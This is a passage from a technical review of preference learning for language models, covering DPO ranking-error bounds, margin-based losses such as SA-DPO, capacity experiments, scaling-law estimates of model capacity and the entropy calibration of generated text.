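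The result for preference comparisons does not depend on how ties are counted, although the tie-breaking rule does matter in a related theorem. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) counts a tie as half an error there, and the lower limit on Γ falls from 1 to one half. For preference comparisons, a regular class also contains a function that strictly prefers the wrong response. Equicontinuity keeps its score difference below ε, so its excess logistic loss is below 2ε, and the proof works without the zero function.

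Equicontinuity is a more serious restriction. For any pair of responses, a regular class contains a function that scores them differently. If the class is also closed under scaling, multiplying that function by a large constant makes the difference arbitrarily large, so the class cannot be equicontinuous. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network whose last-layer weights can grow without limit. It also does not apply to a finite set of prompts and responses, because the smallest of finitely many positive caps is still positive, though it may be tiny.

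Mohri and Zhong write that large language models "naturally satisfy this property" because they compute continuous functions. But the property requires a common limit on how fast scores can change across the whole class, which the continuity of each function doesn't guarantee. *Ranking with Abstention* gives clear examples of classes with such a limit, namely linear models and networks with one hidden layer, both with capped weights. If a linear model's weights are capped at 10, inputs 0.001 apart have scores that differ by at most 0.01. Later in *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong themselves describe language models as having unbounded scores.

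The result for capped classes comes from Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*. As a remedy, their *Ranking with Abstention* lets the learner decline to rank inputs that are close together, for a fixed penalty. In a test on small photographs, the average penalty without abstention was 8.33%. Declining pairs closer than 0.7 on the paper's distance scale, at a penalty of 0.1 each, gave 8.25%, a difference within the variation between runs. Close pairs therefore do not seem to have caused many of the errors in this test.

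### When the loss itself is near zero

The abstract of *Mind the Gap* states that minimising the surrogate loss "to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". *Mind the Gap* also has a lay summary, which warns that a model can "appear to perform perfectly on the surrogate" while misranking responses. Taken literally, this is false for the logistic loss. Every misranked comparison has a loss of at least ln 2, so

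ranking error ≤ average loss / ln 2

for any class and any distribution. An average loss of 0.07 allows at most about 10% of comparisons to be wrong. In the theorem's proof, the zero function has a loss of 0.693. Only its excess over the best in a very limited class is near zero.

Mohri and Zhong prove that a loss near zero guarantees correct rankings on a finite set of comparisons if people never disagree about any of them, some function in H ranks them all correctly, and H is closed under scaling. The scaling argument for perfect classifiers shows that such a loss is achievable. With 20,000 equally weighted comparisons, a single mistake adds at least 0.000035 to the average loss, so any lower loss means a perfect ranking. The result doesn't cover how the model ranks new comparisons.

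Real preferences are noisy, which keeps the loss well above zero. If people choose the better response 73% of the time, no function can have a loss below 0.58, and the inequality allows a ranking error of up to 84%. A useful guarantee therefore has to use excess loss. The classical square-root bound still works if we measure the excess from the minimum over all functions, but developers do not know that minimum. If we measure it from the lowest loss in the model class instead, the minimizability gap appears again, and the theorem applies when the class is equicontinuous.

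### Requiring a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose making the model separate the responses by a margin γ. They first consider classes in which every function separates every pair by at least γ. For these classes, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ, apart from the minimizability gaps. But a network whose scores vary continuously with the prompt violates the margin condition if it prefers one response for some prompts and the other for others, because the two scores must be equal somewhere in between.

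They therefore put the margin into the loss instead. The *margin-shifted loss* is φ(d − γ). With γ = 4, a pair ranked correctly by 2 still has a loss of φ(−2) = 2.13, so training continues to push the scores apart. Every misranked pair has a loss of at least φ(−γ), which gives

ranking error ≤ average shifted loss / φ(−γ)

Rewritten in terms of excess loss, and again leaving out the minimizability gaps, this becomes

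excess ranking error ≤ excess shifted loss / φ(−γ) + A

where A is the *approximation gap*. To calculate it, average the lowest shifted loss that H can reach on each pair, divide by φ(−γ), and subtract the average of the lowest ranking errors. A tends to zero if some function in H ranks everything correctly and scores can grow without limit. If score differences cannot exceed K, A is at least

φ(K − γ) / φ(−γ)

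even when a perfect ranking exists. Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the *margin-capacity profile* and use it to compare losses when K is smaller than γ.

When K = 2 and γ = 4, the ratio for the logistic loss is 0.53, close to 2/4 because the loss is almost linear for badly violated margins. The cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v)³, gives a ratio of 3³/5³ = 0.216. The table gives the ratio for other losses and smaller margins, with K = 2 throughout.

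| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Mohri and Zhong conclude that models with limited capacity get better guarantees from losses that grow faster for large violations. But the ratios are only upper limits on error. A model that separated every pair by 2 in the right direction would make no mistakes under any of these losses.

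A faster-growing loss can also select a worse model. Suppose H has two members and γ = 4. Model A ranks 95% of pairs correctly and 5% wrongly, all with a margin of 2. Model B ranks 88% correctly with a margin of 2 and 12% wrongly with a margin of 0.1. The average logistic loss is 2.32 for A and 2.37 for B, so minimizing it selects A. The average cubic hinge loss is 42.8 for A and 39.7 for B, so minimizing it selects B, which ranks more than twice as many pairs wrongly. The worst-case results of Ben-David and colleagues for classifiers are consistent with this.

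The table also casts doubt on the abstract's description of a margin as "necessary" for consistency. The inequality holds at γ = 0, where it is the earlier ln 2 bound, and the ratio is lowest there. The negative theorem doesn't rule out the new bound because the new bound includes the added term A. In the theorem's example, with ε = 0.01, A is at least 0.993 without a margin and 0.998 with a margin of 4, so the bound allows nearly any error in both cases. Margins don't fix the length-based reward model either, because the shifted logistic loss still gives a negative w for any γ.

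A larger margin reduces the multiplier on the excess loss, from 1.44 at γ = 0 to 0.25 at γ = 4, but it also makes the shifted loss larger. Shifting the exponential loss by γ only multiplies it by e^γ, and Mohri and Zhong prove that the two effects then cancel exactly, so the bound does not depend on the margin.

Adding a margin to the loss distorts the scores even for a tabular policy with unlimited data. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, the ordinary logistic loss is lowest when their scores also differ by 1. With a margin of 4, it is lowest when the scores differ by about 4.5. The responses are still ranked correctly, but DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on the score differences matching the reward differences.

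### Smaller margins for similar responses

A fixed margin treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" like two answers that disagree. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin proportional to a distance Δ between the responses. Applied to DPO, this gives *structure-aware DPO*, or SA-DPO. When people preferred y₁ to y₂, its loss is

−ln σ( r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − τ · Δ(y₁, y₂) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward and τ sets the scale. The distance could be an edit distance, the gap between two scores from a stronger reward model, or one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent their meanings). With τ = 3.4, responses at a distance of 0.02 have a margin of 0.07, and responses at a distance of 0.5 have a margin of 1.7.

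This relaxes the requirement on near-synonyms relative to a fixed margin, but not relative to ordinary DPO, which has no margin. For the same scores, SA-DPO's loss is at least as high as DPO's, and its gradient pushes the responses apart at least as strongly.

Mohri and Zhong argue that one pair of very similar responses can make the multiplier in the uniform bound arbitrarily large. This cannot happen with the shifted logistic loss, because 1/φ(−γ) never exceeds 1.44. Their guarantee for structure-aware margins also requires dividing each pair's loss by φ(−τΔ), which the SA-DPO objective does not do. Without that weight, the same argument gives only the ln 2 bound, applied to a loss at least as high as DPO's. The case for SA-DPO therefore depends on its empirical results.

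### Implicit rewards and response probabilities

For DPO, all these bounds concern the ranking by implicit reward. But users receive responses sampled from the policy, which can still favour the worse response if the reference policy does, as in the previous section's two-response example. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the reference policy gives the worse response e^c times the probability of the better one, the trained policy ranks them correctly exactly when the pair's DPO loss is at most −ln σ(βc).

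For responses of 200 tokens, c = 20 is an average difference of 0.1 nats per token. If β = 0.1, the loss on the pair must then fall from 0.693 to below 0.127 before the better response becomes more probable. At a loss of 0.2, the implicit reward is already 1.5 higher for the better response, but the worse response is still more than 100 times as probable under the policy.

Yang and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of a margin. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge loss that reaches zero once the policy favours the better response as much as the reference policy does. If the reference policy favours the worse response, this target margin is negative, so the hinge loss can reach zero while the policy still ranks the worse response higher. More capacity would not change the target, because the reference policy determines it.

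The exact optimum would still rank most pairs correctly by probability. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a 2023 model, Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect optimisation would rank between 90% and 100% of pairs correctly on one validation set, depending on β. The actual model ranked 42% correctly. Differences in length lower that figure, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality, but adjusting for length raised it only to 54%. The calculation assumes that the policy can set each pair's probabilities freely, so the shortfall could come from limited capacity, training that stops early, or both. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest. Accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only with much longer training, after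 the model had begun to overfit.

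## Fine-tuning experiments that test the capacity explanation

To test whether limited capacity explains DPO's errors, researchers can keep the loss and the data fixed and change only the set of functions the model can compute. Most experiments published alongside the theory instead keep the model and replace DPO's loss with a new one, which may perform better because it regularises the model, trains faster or has better settings.

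### The three-response example with finite counts

Gopalan and colleagues ran their three-response example numerically, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a policy with one weight, θ. They compared DPO and AuxDPO with IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, and DPOP, which adds a penalty that encourages a high probability for the preferred response. In the unbalanced run, responses 1 and 3 were compared 50 times and each other pair 5 times. In the balanced run, every pair was compared 10 times.

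| Method | θ, unbalanced | Expected reward, unbalanced | θ, balanced | Expected reward, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.97 | – | – |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

This test isolates capacity. The two DPO values of θ exactly minimise the expected loss for those proportions with β = 1, so sampling noise and poor optimisation don't affect them. With the same loss and unlimited comparisons, a tabular policy would reach an expected reward of 1.58 under either mix. RLHF with the true reward and the same single weight would reach about 1.42. But these numbers follow from the theory, so we can't use them to judge whether the effect is large in a language model.

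### AuxDPO on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of three language models. They used two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, which they turned into comparisons by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the transfer tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general collection of comparisons.

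Accuracy is how often the model gave the preferred response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained policy, with DPO first and AuxDPO second.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, transfer | RewardBench 2, in-domain | RewardBench 2, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
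| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, but reporting the results as relative changes makes the differences look larger than they are. For example, the 8B model's in-domain MMLU-Pro results are consistent with accuracy rising from 49% to 77% with DPO and to 80% with AuxDPO.

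In a second test, the 8B model wrote answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%.

Under the misspecification theory, a policy can end up worse than its starting point, but training on data unlike the test data could cause the same drop. The results for IPO and DPOP also suggest that something besides misspecification is involved. In the unbalanced three-response example, both methods moved θ in the wrong direction, as DPO did. Yet on the written answers, IPO achieved 38% of AuxDPO's improvement over DPO, and DPOP achieved 46%.

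AuxDPO could share some of this other benefit. An offset δ that absorbs part of the loss on a comparison weakens that comparison's influence on the policy, much as a regulariser would. A run with the same offsets but without the constraint that links them to the policy's gradients would help separate the two effects.

Another set of runs comes closer to testing capacity. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the models' layers. For the in-domain tests, they also trained the last layer alone, or a small *LoRA* adapter in that layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the *rank*. The adapter in these runs had rank 4. A rank-16 adapter can make every change that a rank-4 adapter can, so raising the rank enlarges the hypothesis class.

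Each setting had 20 runs with different random seeds, and the data and optimisation settings stayed the same. Accuracy tended to rise with the share of trainable layers, with diminishing returns beyond 75%. Gopalan and colleagues report in text and plots that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, which fits the capacity explanation. But DPO also trails AuxDPO in the table above, which comes from full fine-tuning, where the restriction is weakest. The gap also does not shrink steadily in larger models. On the in-domain RewardBench 2 test, it is 9 to 11 points at all three sizes.

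### SA-DPO against DPO and SimPO

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO. SA-DPO sets a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning. SimPO uses a fixed margin and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, both with LoRA adapters of rank 32. They split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning between the two responses, measured ranking accuracy on each half, and averaged the results over five runs.

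| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

Most of these differences are larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.6 points or less outside the most ambiguous fifth. Mohri and Zhong chose SimPO's margin of 0.7 by grid search and scaled SA-DPO's margins to have the same average, so it is less likely that SA-DPO did better simply because its margins were larger. However, every model on a given dataset used the same adapter rank, so the comparison does not test whether limited capacity was what held DPO back.

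The Qwen models also wrote responses to 200 conversational prompts. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, chose SA-DPO's over DPO's 58.5% of the time. If the two methods were equally good, the result would fall between about 43% and 57% in 95% of such tests, so SA-DPO's advantage with this judge is probably real. People or another judge model might give a different result.

In another experiment, meant to test capacity more directly, Mohri and Zhong restricted Llama 3 8B with rank-8 adapters and trained it on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons with a margin of 1. Over five runs, ranking accuracy averaged 71.6% with DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge loss. They present this as support for their theory that faster-growing losses suit models with limited capacity.

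But the last result implies that a rank-8 adapter can rank nearly all these pairs correctly, so limited capacity did not prevent DPO from doing the same. Human choices are noisy, so accuracy this high probably comes from pairs the model trained on. Mohri and Zhong trained for 550 steps to rule out insufficient training, yet they attribute the cubic loss's success to its larger gradients, which is an explanation about optimisation.

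Their test on near-synonyms has the same problem. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of almost identical responses, with five seeds. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, with the two scores about 1.7 apart, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003, with the scores about 6.3 apart. A gap of 6.3 gives a DPO loss of only 0.002, so the model class contained a much better solution for the DPO loss than DPO training found. SA-DPO also separated the near-synonyms almost four times as far as DPO did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that SA-DPO relaxes the pressure to tell them apart.

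### RLHF and DPO with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues restricted the policy and the reward model separately. They started from GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They then trained policies on 10,000 prompts with RLHF or online DPO, evaluated them on 2,000 more, and repeated each experiment with three seeds.

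Shi and colleagues restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. RLHF, which could use the true reward directly, then outperformed online DPO, as their theory predicts. When they instead restricted the reward model by freezing everything except its last layer and output head, DPO outperformed RLHF. RLHF also did worse than DPO when they restricted both, which they attribute to the very weak reward model.

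The frozen-policy result is more useful because RLHF and DPO share the same restriction and the same true reward. However, RLHF's better performance does not by itself show that the restriction caused it. When Shi and colleagues trained every layer and multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4, RLHF had a clear advantage at the larger scales. They attribute this to online DPO's objective becoming a worse approximation of RLHF's. The relevant measure is therefore how much RLHF's advantage grows when the layers are frozen and the reward scale stays the same.

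The restricted-reward test varies more than capacity. The strong reward model is the true reward, whereas the weak one learned from a finite set of comparisons. DPO received exact preference probabilities calculated from the true reward, so even a reward model with every layer trainable could still have lost to it because of estimation error.

In a separate experiment on dataset size, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting network on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Every trained model fitted at least 85% of its training comparisons, but the reward model did better than the policy on smaller datasets. That result alone could lead someone to mistake a shortage of data for a shortage of capacity.

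### Changing rank or size with the loss fixed

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss fixed and varies the adapter rank. It is mainly about ADPO, which applies the logistic loss at each token instead of once for the whole response. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Trainable weights | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|
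| LoRA, rank 4 | 63.5% | 65.8% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| All weights | 64.4% | 67.3% |

DPO's highest and lowest scores differ by 0.8 points, or about 11 of the 1,319 test problems, and its accuracy doesn't rise steadily with rank, so this is close to a null result for DPO. A rank-4 adapter may already have enough capacity for this task, or something other than capacity may limit DPO. ADPO's lead over DPO grows from 2.3 points at rank 4 to 4.4 at rank 64, and is still 3.0 with all weights trainable. If that lead came from making up for a lack of capacity, it should have shrunk as the model class grew, so a new loss can evidently beat DPO for other reasons.

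Despite the null result, rank may still affect what a model can fit. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 example instructions and answers, changing only the rank. The final training loss fell from 1.127 at rank 4 to 1.095 at rank 8, 1.049 at rank 16 and 0.991 at rank 32. The experiment used ordinary supervised training with a single seed. Part of the drop could come from faster learning at higher ranks, and a lower training loss does not necessarily mean better predictions on new data.

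Comparisons at a single rank can also mislead. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with several proposed improvements, again in supervised training. On Gemma 3 1B, the methods never differed by more than 1.67% in mathematics or 2.15% in coding at any rank tested, but their order changed with rank. The variant PiSSA started behind plain LoRA and overtook it as the rank rose, while MiLoRA tended to lead at low ranks and then lost its advantage. A preference loss that scores two points higher than another at one rank might likewise score lower at a different rank.

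Changing the size of the whole model is a less precise test, because larger models also learn more in pretraining. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO's GSM8K accuracy rises from 64.4% with Llama 3 8B to 88.1% with the 70B version, but the larger model was probably better at mathematics before preference training began.

Larger reward models don't always do better. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that some reward models from the InternLM2 and Skywork families, which output only a score, did better with 7 or 8 billion parameters than with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which reason in writing before they judge, improved steadily from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters on the average of three benchmarks. With perfect training and unlimited data, a richer class can't have a higher best-in-class loss, so the reversals in the older models probably come from differences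 in data, training or benchmarks.

### Varying the comparisons and the model together

In theory, with unlimited data, the mix of comparisons affects a restricted DPO policy but not a tabular one. Researchers could test this with a known reward by training DPO policies on two mixes of comparisons at several adapter ranks. If limited capacity is the problem, the two policies should become more alike as the rank rises. With finite data the mix affects any model, so they would also need to add comparisons until the remaining difference stopped shrinking. Gopalan and colleagues varied the mix in their three-response example and the share of trainable layers in their language models, but the decisive test would vary both in the same model.

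Even that test could not prove that a class is too small, because training may fail to reach a better function that the class contains. When training does find one, as SA-DPO did for the near-synonyms, capacity was sufficient. Showing that no setting of the weights does better requires a proof, and for networks of this size the existing proofs cover only much simpler policies. Experiments can measure how much accuracy improves when more weights are trainable, and in the GSM8K test DPO gained less than one point.

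## How far large networks close the gap

A common reply to the arguments so far is that modern networks are so large that they behave as if their capacity were unlimited. DPO's small gain from extra trainable weights is consistent with this view, and the universal approximation theorem seems to support it.

### What universal approximation promises

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, credit the first versions of the theorem to Cybenko and Hornik, around 1989. In a typical version, for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer has output within ε of that function throughout the region.

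The theorem lets the size of the network depend on the target and the tolerance, so it does not give one size that works for every target.

A network with one input and a single hidden layer of ReLU units shows why. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) point out in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* that the graph of such a network consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, with at most one kink per unit. Suppose a million inputs lie along a line and their labels alternate between + and −. A network with 1,000 hidden units has at most 1,001 straight pieces, and each piece can change sign only once, so the network gets at least 49.9% of the labels wrong whatever its weights. A network with a million units can get them all right, but it would get at least 49.9% wrong on a billion alternating inputs. Extra layers can produce many more pieces from the same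 number of units, but the number of pieces is still finite for any fixed ReLU architecture.

A fixed architecture does have a weaker guarantee. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that, under mild conditions, the best network of a given architecture has a lower squared error than the best constant prediction if the average outcome depends on the input at all. Logistic regression has no such guarantee. But the improvement can be tiny. On the million alternating labels, the 1,000-unit network can reduce the squared error by at most 0.2%.

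### Infinite networks and trained networks

A learner is *consistent* if, for any data distribution, its error converges to the Bayes-optimal error as the data grow. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, prove that some neural networks are consistent classifiers when their width and depth are both infinite.

Their proof uses the fact that training an infinitely wide network is, under certain conditions, equivalent to using a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between a new input and the training examples. As the depth also goes to infinity, the network becomes one of three simple classifiers, depending on its activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies). Some networks output the label of the nearest training example. Others always output the most common label in the training set.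 The rest take a weighted vote among the training examples, in which an example at distance r has a weight of roughly 1/r^α and the activation function determines α.

The vote is consistent when α equals d, the dimension of the data. The number of examples within distance r grows like r^d, so if α is smaller than d, the many distant examples outweigh the nearby ones. If α is larger, the few nearest examples dominate the result. When α = d, each doubling of the distance adds about the same total weight. As the data accumulate, more of these doublings lie close to the new input, so nearby examples carry a growing share of the weight.

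For two-dimensional data, a simple cubic activation function gives α = 2. ReLU, a much more popular choice, gives a classifier that outputs the same label for every input, so infinite size is not enough for consistency. Real ReLU networks plainly do better than this constant classifier, so the infinite limit also describes the networks people use poorly. And the consistent classifier keeps every training example and uses all of them for each prediction, which no fixed set of weights can do as the training set keeps growing.

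Holzmüller and Steinwart study finite-width networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. For a large family of distributions with a single input feature, they prove that the probability that training gets stuck at a poor solution tends to one as the width and the amount of data grow together at suitable rates. Gradient descent on these networks is therefore not universally consistent.

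The cause is a common way of initialising the network, which sets every bias to zero and so puts all the kinks at x = 0. In one illustration, 300 data points follow a curve on each side of zero, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. A network with 16 hidden units can fit the curves well if it has kinks among the data. But during training the kinks never leave the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, so the network fits one straight line to the points on the left and another to those on the right.

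This is a failure of training rather than capacity. The class contains a good function, and widening the network lowers the best-in-class error further, but the optimisation error remains. Holzmüller and Steinwart mention Steinwart's earlier proposal to scatter the initial kinks among the data points, which would leave the class unchanged.

### The capacity term in scaling laws

Neither theorem says how far a real language model is from the Bayes-optimal predictor. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from *scaling laws*, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

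L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. E estimates the loss that no model can avoid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets A/N^α as approximation error and B/D^β as the estimation error from limited data. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) call the term in N "undercapacity" and note that it is the only part of the excess loss that remains with unlimited data and training.

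*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the formula to the 2022 data and obtained A = 478 and α = 0.347. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the capacity term is then 478/5,840, or about 0.08 nats per token. The paper also found that the formula fitted those data less well than standard regression methods did.

A more recent fit comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, who trained models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. In the additive formula, extra data lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. Videau and colleagues found that extra data help larger models more, so they added an exponent k that lets size and data interact:

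L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With unlimited data, the capacity term is A/N^α in the additive formula and (A/N^α)^k in the coupled one. The table lists both in nats per token, calculated from each formula's fitted coefficients.

| | Additive formula | Coupled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Capacity term, 7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Total loss with unlimited data, 7 billion parameters | 1.97 | 1.86 |
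| Capacity term, 1 trillion parameters | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Increase in size that halves the capacity term | 8 times | 21 times |

A capacity term of 0.22 means that the 7-billion-parameter model assigns the correct token, on geometric average, 80% of the probability an ideal predictor would. At 0.72 the figure is 49%. The two formulas give nearly the same total loss but very different splits between the part that is unavoidable and the part a larger model could remove.

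The coupled formula predicts better, with an average error of 0.7% on three held-out runs of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, against 5.2% for the additive formula. But these tests check only the total loss. Videau and colleagues warn that their data do not determine how much of the loss is a constant floor, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) had the same problem with 117 training runs on code. The additive formula put the floor at 0.22, while a more flexible formula put it at zero and fitted slightly better. A floor of zero would mean that a large enough model could predict every token of code with certainty, which is hard to believe.

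The capacity term is a rough estimate for other reasons too. It describes the models that training found, so it includes any optimisation error that shrinks with size. Bryant and Liu add that the constants hold only for one family of architectures, one data distribution and one training recipe. Videau and colleagues also held out their models above 2.15 billion parameters to test the formulas, so the trillion-parameter figures extrapolate to models more than 400 times larger than any in the fit.

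Even an accurate estimate would be an average over tokens. A capacity term of 0.04 nats could mean a slight error on every token, or perfect predictions on 99% of tokens and a shortfall of 4 nats on the other 1%, where the model would give the correct token about 1/55 of its true probability. A small average does not rule out the second pattern, because a restricted learner trades errors on some inputs against errors on others.

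### Large models with limited data

A model can also be effectively unlimited relative to its data and still fall well short of the best predictor. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, kept the data fixed at 200 million tokens and varied the number of parameters. With standard settings, larger models eventually did worse because they overfitted. With much stronger regularisation, the loss fell steadily and followed

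3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model was already within 0.04 of the limit for infinite size. More parameters of the same kind could gain almost nothing, but averaging the outputs of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered the limit to 3.34, and retuning the training of those models lowered it to 3.27. So the infinite-size limit of 3.43 reflected how training used the data as well as how much data there was.

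Averaging the predictions of models trained from different random seeds reduces error because the models make partly different mistakes. It cannot remove a mistake they all share, including one that every model of that architecture must make. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, therefore split a model's excess loss into a disagreement part, which an ensemble recovers, and a shared part, which remains. For one family of public models, DataDecide trained on the C4 web corpus, their fits imply that making the models ten times larger reduces the shared part by about 42% and the disagreement part by about 31%.

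This matters for anyone who uses disagreement between models as a warning of error, because models that are all too small in the same way can agree and be wrong, much as the Bayesian learner with no correct hypothesis became certain of a harm rate of 0.3. The problem shrinks with size, since the shared part falls faster, but it does not disappear at any size measured. The shared part is also an imperfect measure of capacity, because it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss and because models trained on the same limited data will share some mistakes that come from the data.

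### Entropy calibration

Other properties of a model may not improve as fast as its loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average log loss on human text with its *entropy*, which is its average log loss on text it has generated itself. A model is *entropy calibrated* if the two are equal, as they would be for a learner that reproduced the true distribution. Generated text tends to become incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

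This differs from the calibration of answers, which was good even in models with under a billion parameters. Here errors build up as the model continues its own text. In the base models that Cao and colleagues tested, entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

They measured the difference in four model families: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The calibration error followed a power law in model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model ten times larger would have an error about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster, with exponents of around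 −0.13 and −0.35.

It would be easy to conclude that even very large models lack the capacity to write stable prose. But the explanation that Cao and colleagues offer is about data. They imagine a learner that remembers how often it has seen each token, and that goes off course whenever it generates one it saw only once. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^a, the probability of generating such a token shrinks like

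m^(1/a − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens. Code has an a of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. Prose has an a close to 1, which gives an exponent close to zero, because new rare words keep appearing however much text the learner reads. This learner has no capacity limit at all, since it can store a count for every token.

The measurements, however, use the number of parameters in place of m. Cao and colleagues justify this by assuming that model size and dataset size grow in proportion, but note that training details are public only for Pythia. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, so more data cannot explain any improvement with size in that family. In the other families, changes in size, data quantity and data quality could all contribute. The close match between predicted and measured exponents is therefore suggestive, and it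 rests on only three datasets.

There is also a reason why ordinary training might leave this error in place. Suppose we raise the model's probability for every complete text to a power s and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. At s = 1, the log loss changes with s at the rate

log loss − entropy

If the entropy is too high, a slightly larger s would therefore lower the loss. Training should find simple improvements of this sort, but this one is complex because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. A model that generates one token at a time would have to compute how each choice affects everything that might follow.

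Developers instead use shortcuts, such as sampling only from the more likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature (which favours likely tokens) and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy but raised the log loss. They also proved that an efficient procedure could correct the entropy without raising the log loss, if a model can learn to predict the entropy of the remaining text. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token.

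### Limits set by embedding and output dimension

The clearest limits on large networks come from bottlenecks in their design. Many search systems use a network to turn each document and each query into an embedding of d numbers, then return the k documents whose embeddings have the highest inner products with the query's. However many weights the network has, the search can use only the information about a document that is in its d numbers.

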